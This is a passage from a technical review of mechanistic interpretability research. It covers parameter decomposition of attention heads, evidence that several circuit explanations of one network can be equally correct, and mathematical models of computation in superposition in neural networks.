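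They also became harder to interpret. In one test, a language model had to find the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit, and random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. VPD subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, and better than latents trained on the final output. Transcoders can therefore match VPD's reconstruction or its interpretability, but no single kind matched both in these experiments.

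### Attention spread over several heads

VPD may be most useful for attention, which transcoders do not decompose. Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores with pairs of SAE latents, but still treated each head as a unit. A head computes these scores by comparing the attending token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to. A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, and its key matrix stacks their key matrices. A rank-one piece of either matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a vector with a section for each head, so it can belong to several heads at once.

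The score that head $h$ gives to an earlier token is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\text{score}^h = \sum_{c,c'} \big(v_c \cdot x_q\big)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,\big(v_{c'} \cdot x_k\big).$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the normalised vectors of the current and the earlier token, $u_c^h$ is the section of subcomponent $c$ for head $h$, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so we can see how a pair behaves without running the model on any text.

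Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. It is head 1 of layer 1 (counting from zero), and it puts about 60 percent of its attention there. Several other heads in the layer also attend considerably to the previous token, which someone studying heads one by one would miss if they labeled head 1 the previous-token head and stopped there. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this shared behavior to one pair of subcomponents, query 316 and key 329, which are active on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but substantial weights in other heads too. In head 1 and in other heads, the middle factor for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones.

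A subcomponent with weights in several heads is only weak evidence that those heads share a mechanism, because VPD's losses don't discourage subcomponents from spreading over heads. Ablation gave stronger evidence, since removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Removing only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. The behaviour therefore depends on one pair of subcomponents that several heads share. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses more than one head, but the evidence for this is weak.

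Query subcomponent 316 also works with key 119 to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often at longer distances. Key 119 responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words, and is causally important on only 16 percent of tokens. Both of query 316's behaviours depend on it acting together with another subcomponent, so the natural unit here is a pair of subcomponents.

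Query 308 is more specialised and activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually causally important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because its effect depends on finding a matching key subcomponent. This behaviour is mainly in head 3 and partly in head 5, so not everything in the layer is equally spread out across heads. The behaviour is also imprecise, as the model often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

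### Editing the weights by hand

If the pieces are real parts of the network, changing one should change its behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" or "=" would lead to "o". A simple rule about the colon would not work, because colons usually have nothing to do with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in an MLP matrix of layer 2 that responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and left the direction it reads unchanged, but made it write the direction that raises the logit of "o":

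$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right) v_c^\top.$$

This replaces the old piece $u_c v_c^\top$ with a new one. The direction for "o" is $u_o$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new direction needs a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative when it responds to emoticons, and the two minus signs cancel.

The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank matrix to add to the original one. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general. With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit near the emoticons but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both.

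LoRA also had some help from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples. They chose the emoticon task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. The example is better evidence that this subcomponent does what its activations suggest than that editing by hand is a good way to change a model.

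### Cost, constant activity and simplicity

The largest model in these experiments is tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of computation even at that size. In VPD, a single transformer predicts all the causal importances from the activations of the whole network. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this predictor has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. If computation is roughly proportional to weights times training tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Larger models may need a relatively smaller predictor, but nobody has shown this yet. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to need better predictors and better adversarial searches to scale the method up.

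Another objection is that VPD may not separate circuits that are always active, because it tells parts apart mainly by which inputs need them. In the earlier example of a matrix that copies two numbers, suppose two circuits use one number each on every token. The matrix equals $vv^\top + ww^\top$ for any two perpendicular directions $v$ and $w$ of length one. All these divisions need two pieces on every token, so nothing in the losses favours the one that matches the circuits. This could matter a great deal if the circuits most worth understanding are also among the most frequently used. Arora and colleagues found neurons that were active on every dataset, which suggests that some parts of a language model are almost always active.

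Bushnaq replies that VPD can find parts that the model uses almost everywhere, such as the previous-token pair. He concedes that it would have trouble with many circuits in one layer that are all active at every position. If the circuits are sometimes inactive, separating them lowers the training loss, so in theory VPD should separate them. He does not know whether it would succeed in practice for two circuits that are both active very often. The previous-token pair doesn't settle this, because its two pieces are in different matrices, and the difficult case is two constantly active circuits in the same matrix.

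It is also unclear whether VPD measures simplicity correctly. A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can still combine several circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in which groups of eight can sum to rank-one matrices. The frequency loss handles this case, but they expect there may be others, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Rank also depends on how the architecture arranges the weights into matrices. As Braun and colleagues noted about APD, a step that spans two layers can have a higher total rank than the same step in one layer, and so count as less simple.

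Even a short list of weights may need a long explanation of what they compute. VPD keeps the original neurons and their nonlinear function. Several subcomponents can write to the same neuron, and the neuron's output depends on their sum, so one subcomponent's effect on a later one can change with which others are active. Transcoders avoid this by replacing the neurons. To trace a prediction such as "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues have to rely on gradients that hold only for that prompt, as with SAEs on either side of an MLP layer. Early measurements suggest that VPD subcomponents interact more simply than in the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider these measurements conclusive.

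## The case that several divisions are equally correct

Several divisions of the same network may be equally correct. By contrast, people who argue for neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights each claim that one kind of part is closest to how a network really computes.

People who say that several divisions are equally correct can mean different things. The most modest claim is that today's tests fail to single out one explanation of what a network does. A much stronger claim is that no reasonable test could. Others hold that the right explanation depends on its purpose, much as a road map and a geological map of the same country can both be right.

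Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, defend the modest claim that today's tests do not identify a unique explanation. They leave open whether better tests could, and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities and predict the same results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that more than one circuit will generally match a model's behaviour unless researchers add further constraints. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, come closest to the stronger claim that several divisions are equally correct, since they call explanations of language models "inherently non-canonical".

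*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network has no single correct explanation and that the choice among explanations depends on their purpose. It adds that researchers can make that choice objective by specifying which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, though several explanations can still tie.

### Four kinds of non-uniqueness

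Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tests every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and keeps those that still compute XOR without error. It then looks for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations.

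The algorithm-first search starts from a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that encode the results of its intermediate steps. It tests each candidate match with interchange interventions, which replace the chosen neurons' values with their values from another input and make the same swap in the formula. A match is perfect if the formula and the network then give the same output for every pair of inputs.

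| What might have been unique | What the search found in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with zero error |
| The reading of a circuit | 536 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both of the formulas tested |
| The place where an algorithm runs | 159 perfect matches for the two formulas together |

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how this can happen. Let $s$ be the sum of the two inputs, and let

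$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(s), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2s - 1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(s - 1), \quad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2 - 6h_3.$$

The network answers 1 if $y$ is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

| Sum of inputs | $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | $y$ with all three | $y$ without $h_3$ | $y$ without $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions compute XOR. Removing both $h_2$ and $h_3$ makes the network wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1, and removing $h_1$ makes it always output 0. So $h_1$ and $h_2$ form a perfect circuit, as do $h_1$ and $h_3$, and neither circuit contains a smaller perfect one.

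The circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$ can also be read in more than one way. Each neuron takes three values, so reading it as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff between those values. $h_1$ is OR with a cutoff between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ is AND with a cutoff between 1 and 3. Moving the cutoffs turns $h_1$ into AND and $h_2$ into OR. The output is "OR but not AND" in both cases, and both readings fit the activations on every input. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one trained circuit that show the same ambiguity. In half of them, one neuron is NAND and another is NOR, and in the other half the two are swapped.

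Interchange interventions can settle this particular question. Suppose we run the circuit on two 1s but give $h_1$ the value it has when only one input is 1. Then $y$ is 3 − 6 = −3, and the answer stays 0. This is the expected output if $h_1$ carries OR, which is 1 in both cases. If $h_1$ carried AND, the swap would change AND from 1 to 0 and leave OR at 1, so the answer should become 1.

Many explanations passed even this stricter test. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

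These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas matched perfectly, but two of the four describe the same intermediate steps with 0 and 1 swapped. Other differences were real, since two separate neurons in that network each matched the OR step perfectly. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Spare capacity may therefore be part of the cause, and language models could have less of it because they have to do far more with their neurons.

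### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their main task is indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuits consist of edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP to another. A circuit has to do the task with all other edges set to zero.

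Their method learns a probability $p_e$ of keeping each edge $e$. After finding one circuit, it searches for another. Besides the usual losses for accuracy, sparsity and completeness, the new search has a penalty for reusing edges:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e.$$

$E$ contains all the edges, $R$ contains the edges of the circuits already found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, both with 100 percent accuracy. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps between 5 and 11 percent.

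Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task, had already found backup heads in this model that stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main heads, then take over their function. McGrath and colleagues called a similar kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. Such self-repair makes circuits ambiguous, because removing a head may do little harm even if the model normally relies on it. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether a circuit includes the main head, both heads or neither.

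Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because all of them are active in normal use. But their results don't show that one circuit can do the task in the intact model without the other. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Either the larger circuit depends on the 96 edges the two share, or it works only when almost everything else in the model is turned off.

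Some evidence suggests that the circuits share a crucial core. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty, 11 appeared in all of them, while 20 unrelated circuits of this size would be expected to share none. The 11 edges alone kept more than 90 percent accuracy, and three of them kept 86.7 percent. When Chen and colleagues prohibited those three edges, their method could no longer find a circuit with accuracy above 80 percent.

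They still deny that these edges are indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. When they split the task by the order of the names in the sentence, they found good circuits for each half that avoided all three edges. So whether the core is essential depends on whether the two word orders are treated as one task.

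Chen and colleagues also prove that alternative circuits should be common under certain assumptions. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right answer's score. Keeping the edges that add 1 and 4 gives the same total as keeping those that add 2 and 3. Forty edges have more than a trillion subsets, so many subsets will have nearly equal totals, and a small difference doesn't matter if the right answer's score is far enough above the others. The proof assumes that edges have locally linear effects and leaves out normalisation. It covers only circuits that preserve the model's accuracy, so it supports the claim that this test is too weak to single out one circuit, but not that every test would be.

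### The Lion King neurons

The same question arises for groups of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" instead and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This result shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons matter or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

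In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined this kind of experiment in smaller models. He chose 12 MLP neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

In his first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Resampling the 12 neurons, which means replacing their activations with values from other capital questions, hardly changed the lead, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Arora and colleagues had found similar always-on neurons in Llama. The answer depended on this constant signal, but no evidence showed that it carried information about any particular city. Zero ablation would therefore include these neurons in the circuit, while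 resampling would exclude them.

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the 12 neurons' activations from that run into a run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one.

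| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Of these, questions where disjoint subsets each flip it | Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is only suggestive.

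Simple addition could explain much of it, since the neurons' effects were roughly additive. If each of the 12 neurons reduced the lead by 0.5 logits, any six could reverse a lead of 2.5, so the group could be split into two halves that each reverse it. Reversing a lead of 5 would take 11 neurons, and any two sets of 11 would overlap. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs. Disjoint subsets that flip an answer are therefore not necessarily separate mechanisms.

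The results also provide little evidence about whole circuits. Yavuz intervened only at the last token, didn't trace how the neurons connect to each other or to attention heads, and could find alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had selected. Flipping an answer is also different from producing it. Copying activations from an unrelated question reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 85 to 92 percent, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

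### Listing both routes

Someone who believes in a single right division can reply that redundancy is a fact about the network that a complete description should include. In the small XOR network, $h_1$ detects that at least one input is 1, while $h_2$ and $h_3$ can each keep the output from being 1 when both inputs are 1. The two perfect circuits are incomplete versions of this description. Interchange interventions on the whole network support the full description. When both inputs are 1, giving $h_2$ alone the value it has when only one input is 1 leaves the output at 0, because $h_3$ still keeps it at 0. Changing $h_2$ and $h_3$ together in this way changes the output to 1, as expected if they jointly carry AND.

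*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for an even simpler network, in which two nodes copy the input and the output is 1 if either node is. Either node alone reproduces the output, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle which one to keep because the nodes are interchangeable. But forcing one node to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which a circuit without that node fails to predict. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every such test. More generally, if some explanation passes all the tests exactly, adding tests can only reduce the number that do.

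This reply is strong because most of the evidence concerns which parts to select for one behaviour, not how to divide the network into parts. Chen and colleagues' two circuits are selected from the same heads, MLPs and edges, and Yavuz's subsets come from the same 12 neurons. A list of all the parts and what each contributes could account for all of these selections. The different readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss because the same neurons have different jobs in each reading.

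Two different selections may also contain the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences in five Pythia models, using inputs grouped into bands by how common their words are. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from different samples of the same band shared only about 38 percent of their edges. But in all except the smallest model, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one band helped almost as much on the other bands, so they were not specific to rare or common words.

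Circuits agree less when the extraction method varies. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) extracted circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges. Agreement in how the circuits functioned scored 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The behaviour was mainly in early layers in about 48 percent of the circuits and in late layers in 44 percent. However, a third of the circuits had only ten edges, so some may have been poor circuits rather than equally good alternatives. Among circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs still differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

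### Stricter tests

Requiring circuits to match the model more closely seems to narrow the choice. With one method that Chen and colleagues tried, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6 percent when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. In the XOR example, the two smaller circuits give the right answers, but only the full network gives the right value of $y$ on every input.

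Preferring the shortest description is less decisive. It can't choose between interchangeable parts, and it may reject a quite different explanation merely for having one more node. "Smallest" is also ambiguous, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four main forms of minimality. For example, a circuit may be minimal because no part of it can be removed, even though a completely different circuit is smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they have no general measure of simplicity for pieces of the weights.

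Adversarial parameter decomposition tries to meet a much stricter requirement, that the output survive every ablation of the supposedly unneeded parts. This still allows a choice when two parts can replace each other. In the XOR network, either $h_2$ or $h_3$ can count as unneeded if only the final answer matters, but not both at once. The parts are the same either way, but the requirement doesn't determine which of them to mark as needed.

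Researchers could also apply several tests together. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes sufficiency, necessity, held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds or ties in pruning. A toy explanation of indirect object identification passed most of these checks, but it had not been tested across several seeds or ties, so it could have been one of several equally plausible circuits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a method that aims to recover the whole family of minimal circuits rather than a single one.

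### What stricter tests may not settle

Even perfect testing of the network's behaviour would leave some ambiguity about how to divide it. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers splits equally well along any two perpendicular directions when both pieces are always active. Other layers might read two particular directions separately, which would be a reason to choose that split, but if they don't, the choice is a convention. In larger networks, redundant routes may also depend on context, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

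This does not show that no reasonable test could ever pick out one division. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule would always pick one, so the dispute is about which rules are justified. The purpose of an explanation can justify a rule. One sufficient circuit may be enough to show that a model can do a task, but removing that ability requires finding every route that produces it. These purposes call for different selections of parts, but both selections could come from the same complete decomposition.

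None of these studies provides two complete decompositions of one language model that use different parts and both pass strict tests, which would be the most direct evidence that several divisions are equally correct. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds often contain different latents, but both leave part of the computation unexplained, so their disagreement could come from errors in either one.

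## Whether circuits that share neurons can be told apart

Any method of dividing a network has to account for circuits that share neurons. Besides storing overlapping features, a layer with such circuits has to compute new features from them without letting interference spoil the results. Researchers call this computation in superposition. Whether anyone can separate the circuits depends on how, and how much, networks do this.

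### Many ANDs from few neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how much one layer can compute with shared neurons. Their task starts with $m$ features that are each 0 or 1, and asks for the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute one AND, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With a separate neuron for every pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. The shared version needs far fewer:

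1. Let each neuron read a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. The neuron then fires when at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To find the AND of features A and B, average the activations of all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 20,000 neurons and each reads 5 percent of the features. About 50 neurons then read both A and B. When A and B are active, all 50 fire and their average output is at least 1. When A and C are active instead, only the two or three that also read C fire, so the average over the 50 is about 0.05. No other pair uses all 50 neurons, although each neuron is also used by other pairs.

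The scheme depends on sparsity, because each further active feature adds another 0.05 to the false reading. With A and 20 other features active, the reading for "A and B" averages 1 even though B is absent. If the number of active features stays fixed, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$, but that number is still large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, the power of the logarithm alone is about 25 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs.

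When the inputs overlap, the required width grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. Small reading errors can grow exponentially with depth when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. They sketch a proof that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a deep network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width $d^{1.5}$ on nearly all inputs. They see weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, because slightly changing its activations hardly changes its output.

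They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. Finding a feature in a layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that training produced it or that later layers use it. This is a problem for separating circuits by listing everything a layer represents.

Training can also produce shared codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas such as "$x_3$ and $x_6$, or $x_2$ and $x_4$". They propose that each computed feature has a channel, a set of neurons that receive the same inputs and perform the same operation. Different channels overlap, so each neuron looks polysemantic. But inputs in the same clause have positive weights on the same neurons, so the formula can be recovered from the signs of the weights without running the network.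 These patterns were much more common than expected by chance. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for the channels and their accuracy broke down. Almost all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and the extension to deeper ones is preliminary.

### Packing small networks into a large one

Language models presumably do more than compute ANDs. A more general construction takes $T$ small networks with $d$ neurons per layer and packs them into a large network with $D$ neurons per layer, where $D$ is less than $Td$. At most $z$ of the small networks are in use on any input. Each small neuron gets several neurons in the large network, which all do its job, and their average gives its activation. The large network's weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit:

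$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t.$$

Here $U_t$ averages the copies to recover the activations of circuit $t$, $w_t$ is the circuit's own weight matrix, and $E_t$ writes the result to the copies in the next layer.

Noise arises because an active circuit's signal spills into inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights still process the spillover and return some of it to the active circuits. The first version of the construction, from 2024, relied on an incorrect calculation of how these errors accumulate, and over several layers they grow too fast for it to work. Unless suppressed, the noise grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is tenfold if the small networks have 100 times as many neurons in total as the large one. None of this is visible in a single layer, which is a reason for caution about one-layer toy models.

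The second version gives each circuit a small share of the neurons and ensures that two small neurons from different circuits never have more than one large neuron in common. It also requires an inactive circuit to ignore small inputs. Neurons that only inactive circuits use then output exactly zero, and noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. The typical error in an active circuit at layer $\ell$, from the second layer on, is roughly

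$$\sqrt{(\ell - 1)\,\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}.$$

There can therefore be at most about $D^2/(z d^2)$ circuits, and fewer if every circuit has to work on every input. One layer of a small network has $d^2$ weights and one layer of the large network has $D^2$, so the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them.

A test with hand-coded weights used circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle, layer after layer. Plain rotations don't work, because a rotation passes small noise on at full strength. Each circuit therefore also has a switch $\alpha$, which is 1 when the circuit is in use and 0 otherwise, and which each layer recomputes as

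$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5).$$

This turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1, so small errors in the switch disappear.

The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each. With one circuit in use, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three in use, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. In later layers, the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons of inactive circuits. These neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons.

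Without sharing, 1,000 neurons can hold 250 such circuits. Sharing roughly doubled that number for a few layers, but the formula above, taken literally, would allow about 62,500. Better error correction might help, but fitting many independent circuits into a network this size is evidently hard. Language models may not need so many independent circuits. For example, all the facts whose answer is "Paris" could use the same neurons to produce that answer.

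### A limit on operations

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a similar limit by counting. Suppose an architecture's weights can be set to compute any ordered list of $n$ ANDs. The same ANDs can appear in $n!$ orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(n!)$ bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18 million bits, which at 8 bits per weight takes 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix about 1,500 neurons wide. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n \log n}$, while the number of dimensions needed to store the results grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

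This bound applies to the range of functions an architecture can be made to compute, and one particular function may need much less. Hänni and colleagues' layer of ANDs seems to need less than the bound requires, but it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify an arbitrary list, as Shi and colleagues explain.

A network thus can't perform many more independent operations than it has weights, however many features it represents. This is a good argument for decomposing weights instead of activations. A layer's activations have too few dimensions to give every feature its own perpendicular direction, while the space of all the weights has enough for every operation. The formula for $W$ is also the kind of sum that parameter decomposition is meant to find. However, a single matrix may contain more rank-one pieces than its rank, and training may not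 give operations separate directions even when there is room for them.

Circuits also may not add up in this way. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the example of a network that has to double two features. If the features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Two circuits that each need a weight of 2 would add up to 4, so the real weight is closer to their maximum than to their sum. The shared weight could be called a single component that performs the same operation on both features, but that description works less well when the features overlap only partly and their circuits need different values for the same weight.

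### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a toy network with 50 ReLU neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. APD and SPD divided this network's output matrix differently. Deciding which method was right requires knowing what the network computes, and that turned out to be unclear.

Having fewer neurons than functions isn't enough to show computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the pairwise-AND task, distinguishes the two but notes that they are hard to tell apart when the hidden layer is smaller than the input. A network must at least beat the naive solution, which computes 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An input is uniform between −1 and 1 when it is active, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 functions, the naive loss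 is 1/12, or 0.0833. Braun and colleagues' network had a lower loss.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network embeds its 100 inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along random directions, which overlap slightly. Reading an input back from the stream therefore also picks up a little of the others, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting for that. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

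$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the unwanted mixing. They then varied $M$:

- With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- A network trained with mixing went straight back to the naive loss when they fine-tuned it without mixing, so the mixing was not just helping training find a better solution.
- With random matrices of increasing size, the loss fell until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and then rose.

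The neurons' read and write directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where $M$ is strongest. A hand-built solution based on $M$ alone beat the naive loss but did worse than the trained network, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained. In addition, 0.0833 is exact only without mixing, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Even so, the advantage seems unlikely to come from computing 100 ReLUs, because it disappears when the ReLUs are the whole task.

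*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) got a different result by removing the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and training the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either compute one of two outputs perfectly and miss the other by 1, or share neurons between them and miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so the squared loss is lower if the network gives up on one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so the $L^4$ loss is lower if the outputs share neurons.

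Consistent with this, the networks trained with squared error learned only half of the functions, while those trained with the $L^4$ loss learned all 100 about equally well. The spread of the errors across functions, as a fraction of their mean, was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher exponent from 2.5 to 8. These figures changed by at most 0.003 across ten seeds.

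Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of the mechanism. Each input connects to a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, with weights of about 0.34, and to the other neurons with slightly negative weights. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The decoder mostly just inverts the encoder. When they moved one input's activations to the codeword neurons of another, the network's strongest output was the second input's for every pair with codewords of equal length.

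They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the decoder.

| Network | $L^4$ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed codewords and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Naive solution with an added constant | 26 |
| Naive solution | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

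This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition and that people can separate its circuits afterwards. The network does the task imperfectly, since it shrinks its outputs to limit leakage between codewords. It also has only one layer, so noise can't accumulate across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on it, since the correct answer is fairly well understood.

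How much this says about language models is doubtful, since they don't train on an $L^4$ loss. The loss clearly matters a lot. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and measured the interference that remains under the best linear reading of each feature. When $F$ features share $d$ dimensions, the mean squared interference can't be lower than

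$$\frac{F - d}{d\,(F - 1)}.$$

The three arrows at 120 degrees reach this minimum, which is ¼ for them because their overlap is one half and ¼ is its square. Networks trained with squared error had values 19 to 32 times the minimum, while networks trained with the $L^4$ loss were within 0.02 percent of it. Random directions come about as close, so a low value only means that the features are evenly spread, not that the network learned a clever code.

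### Interference weights

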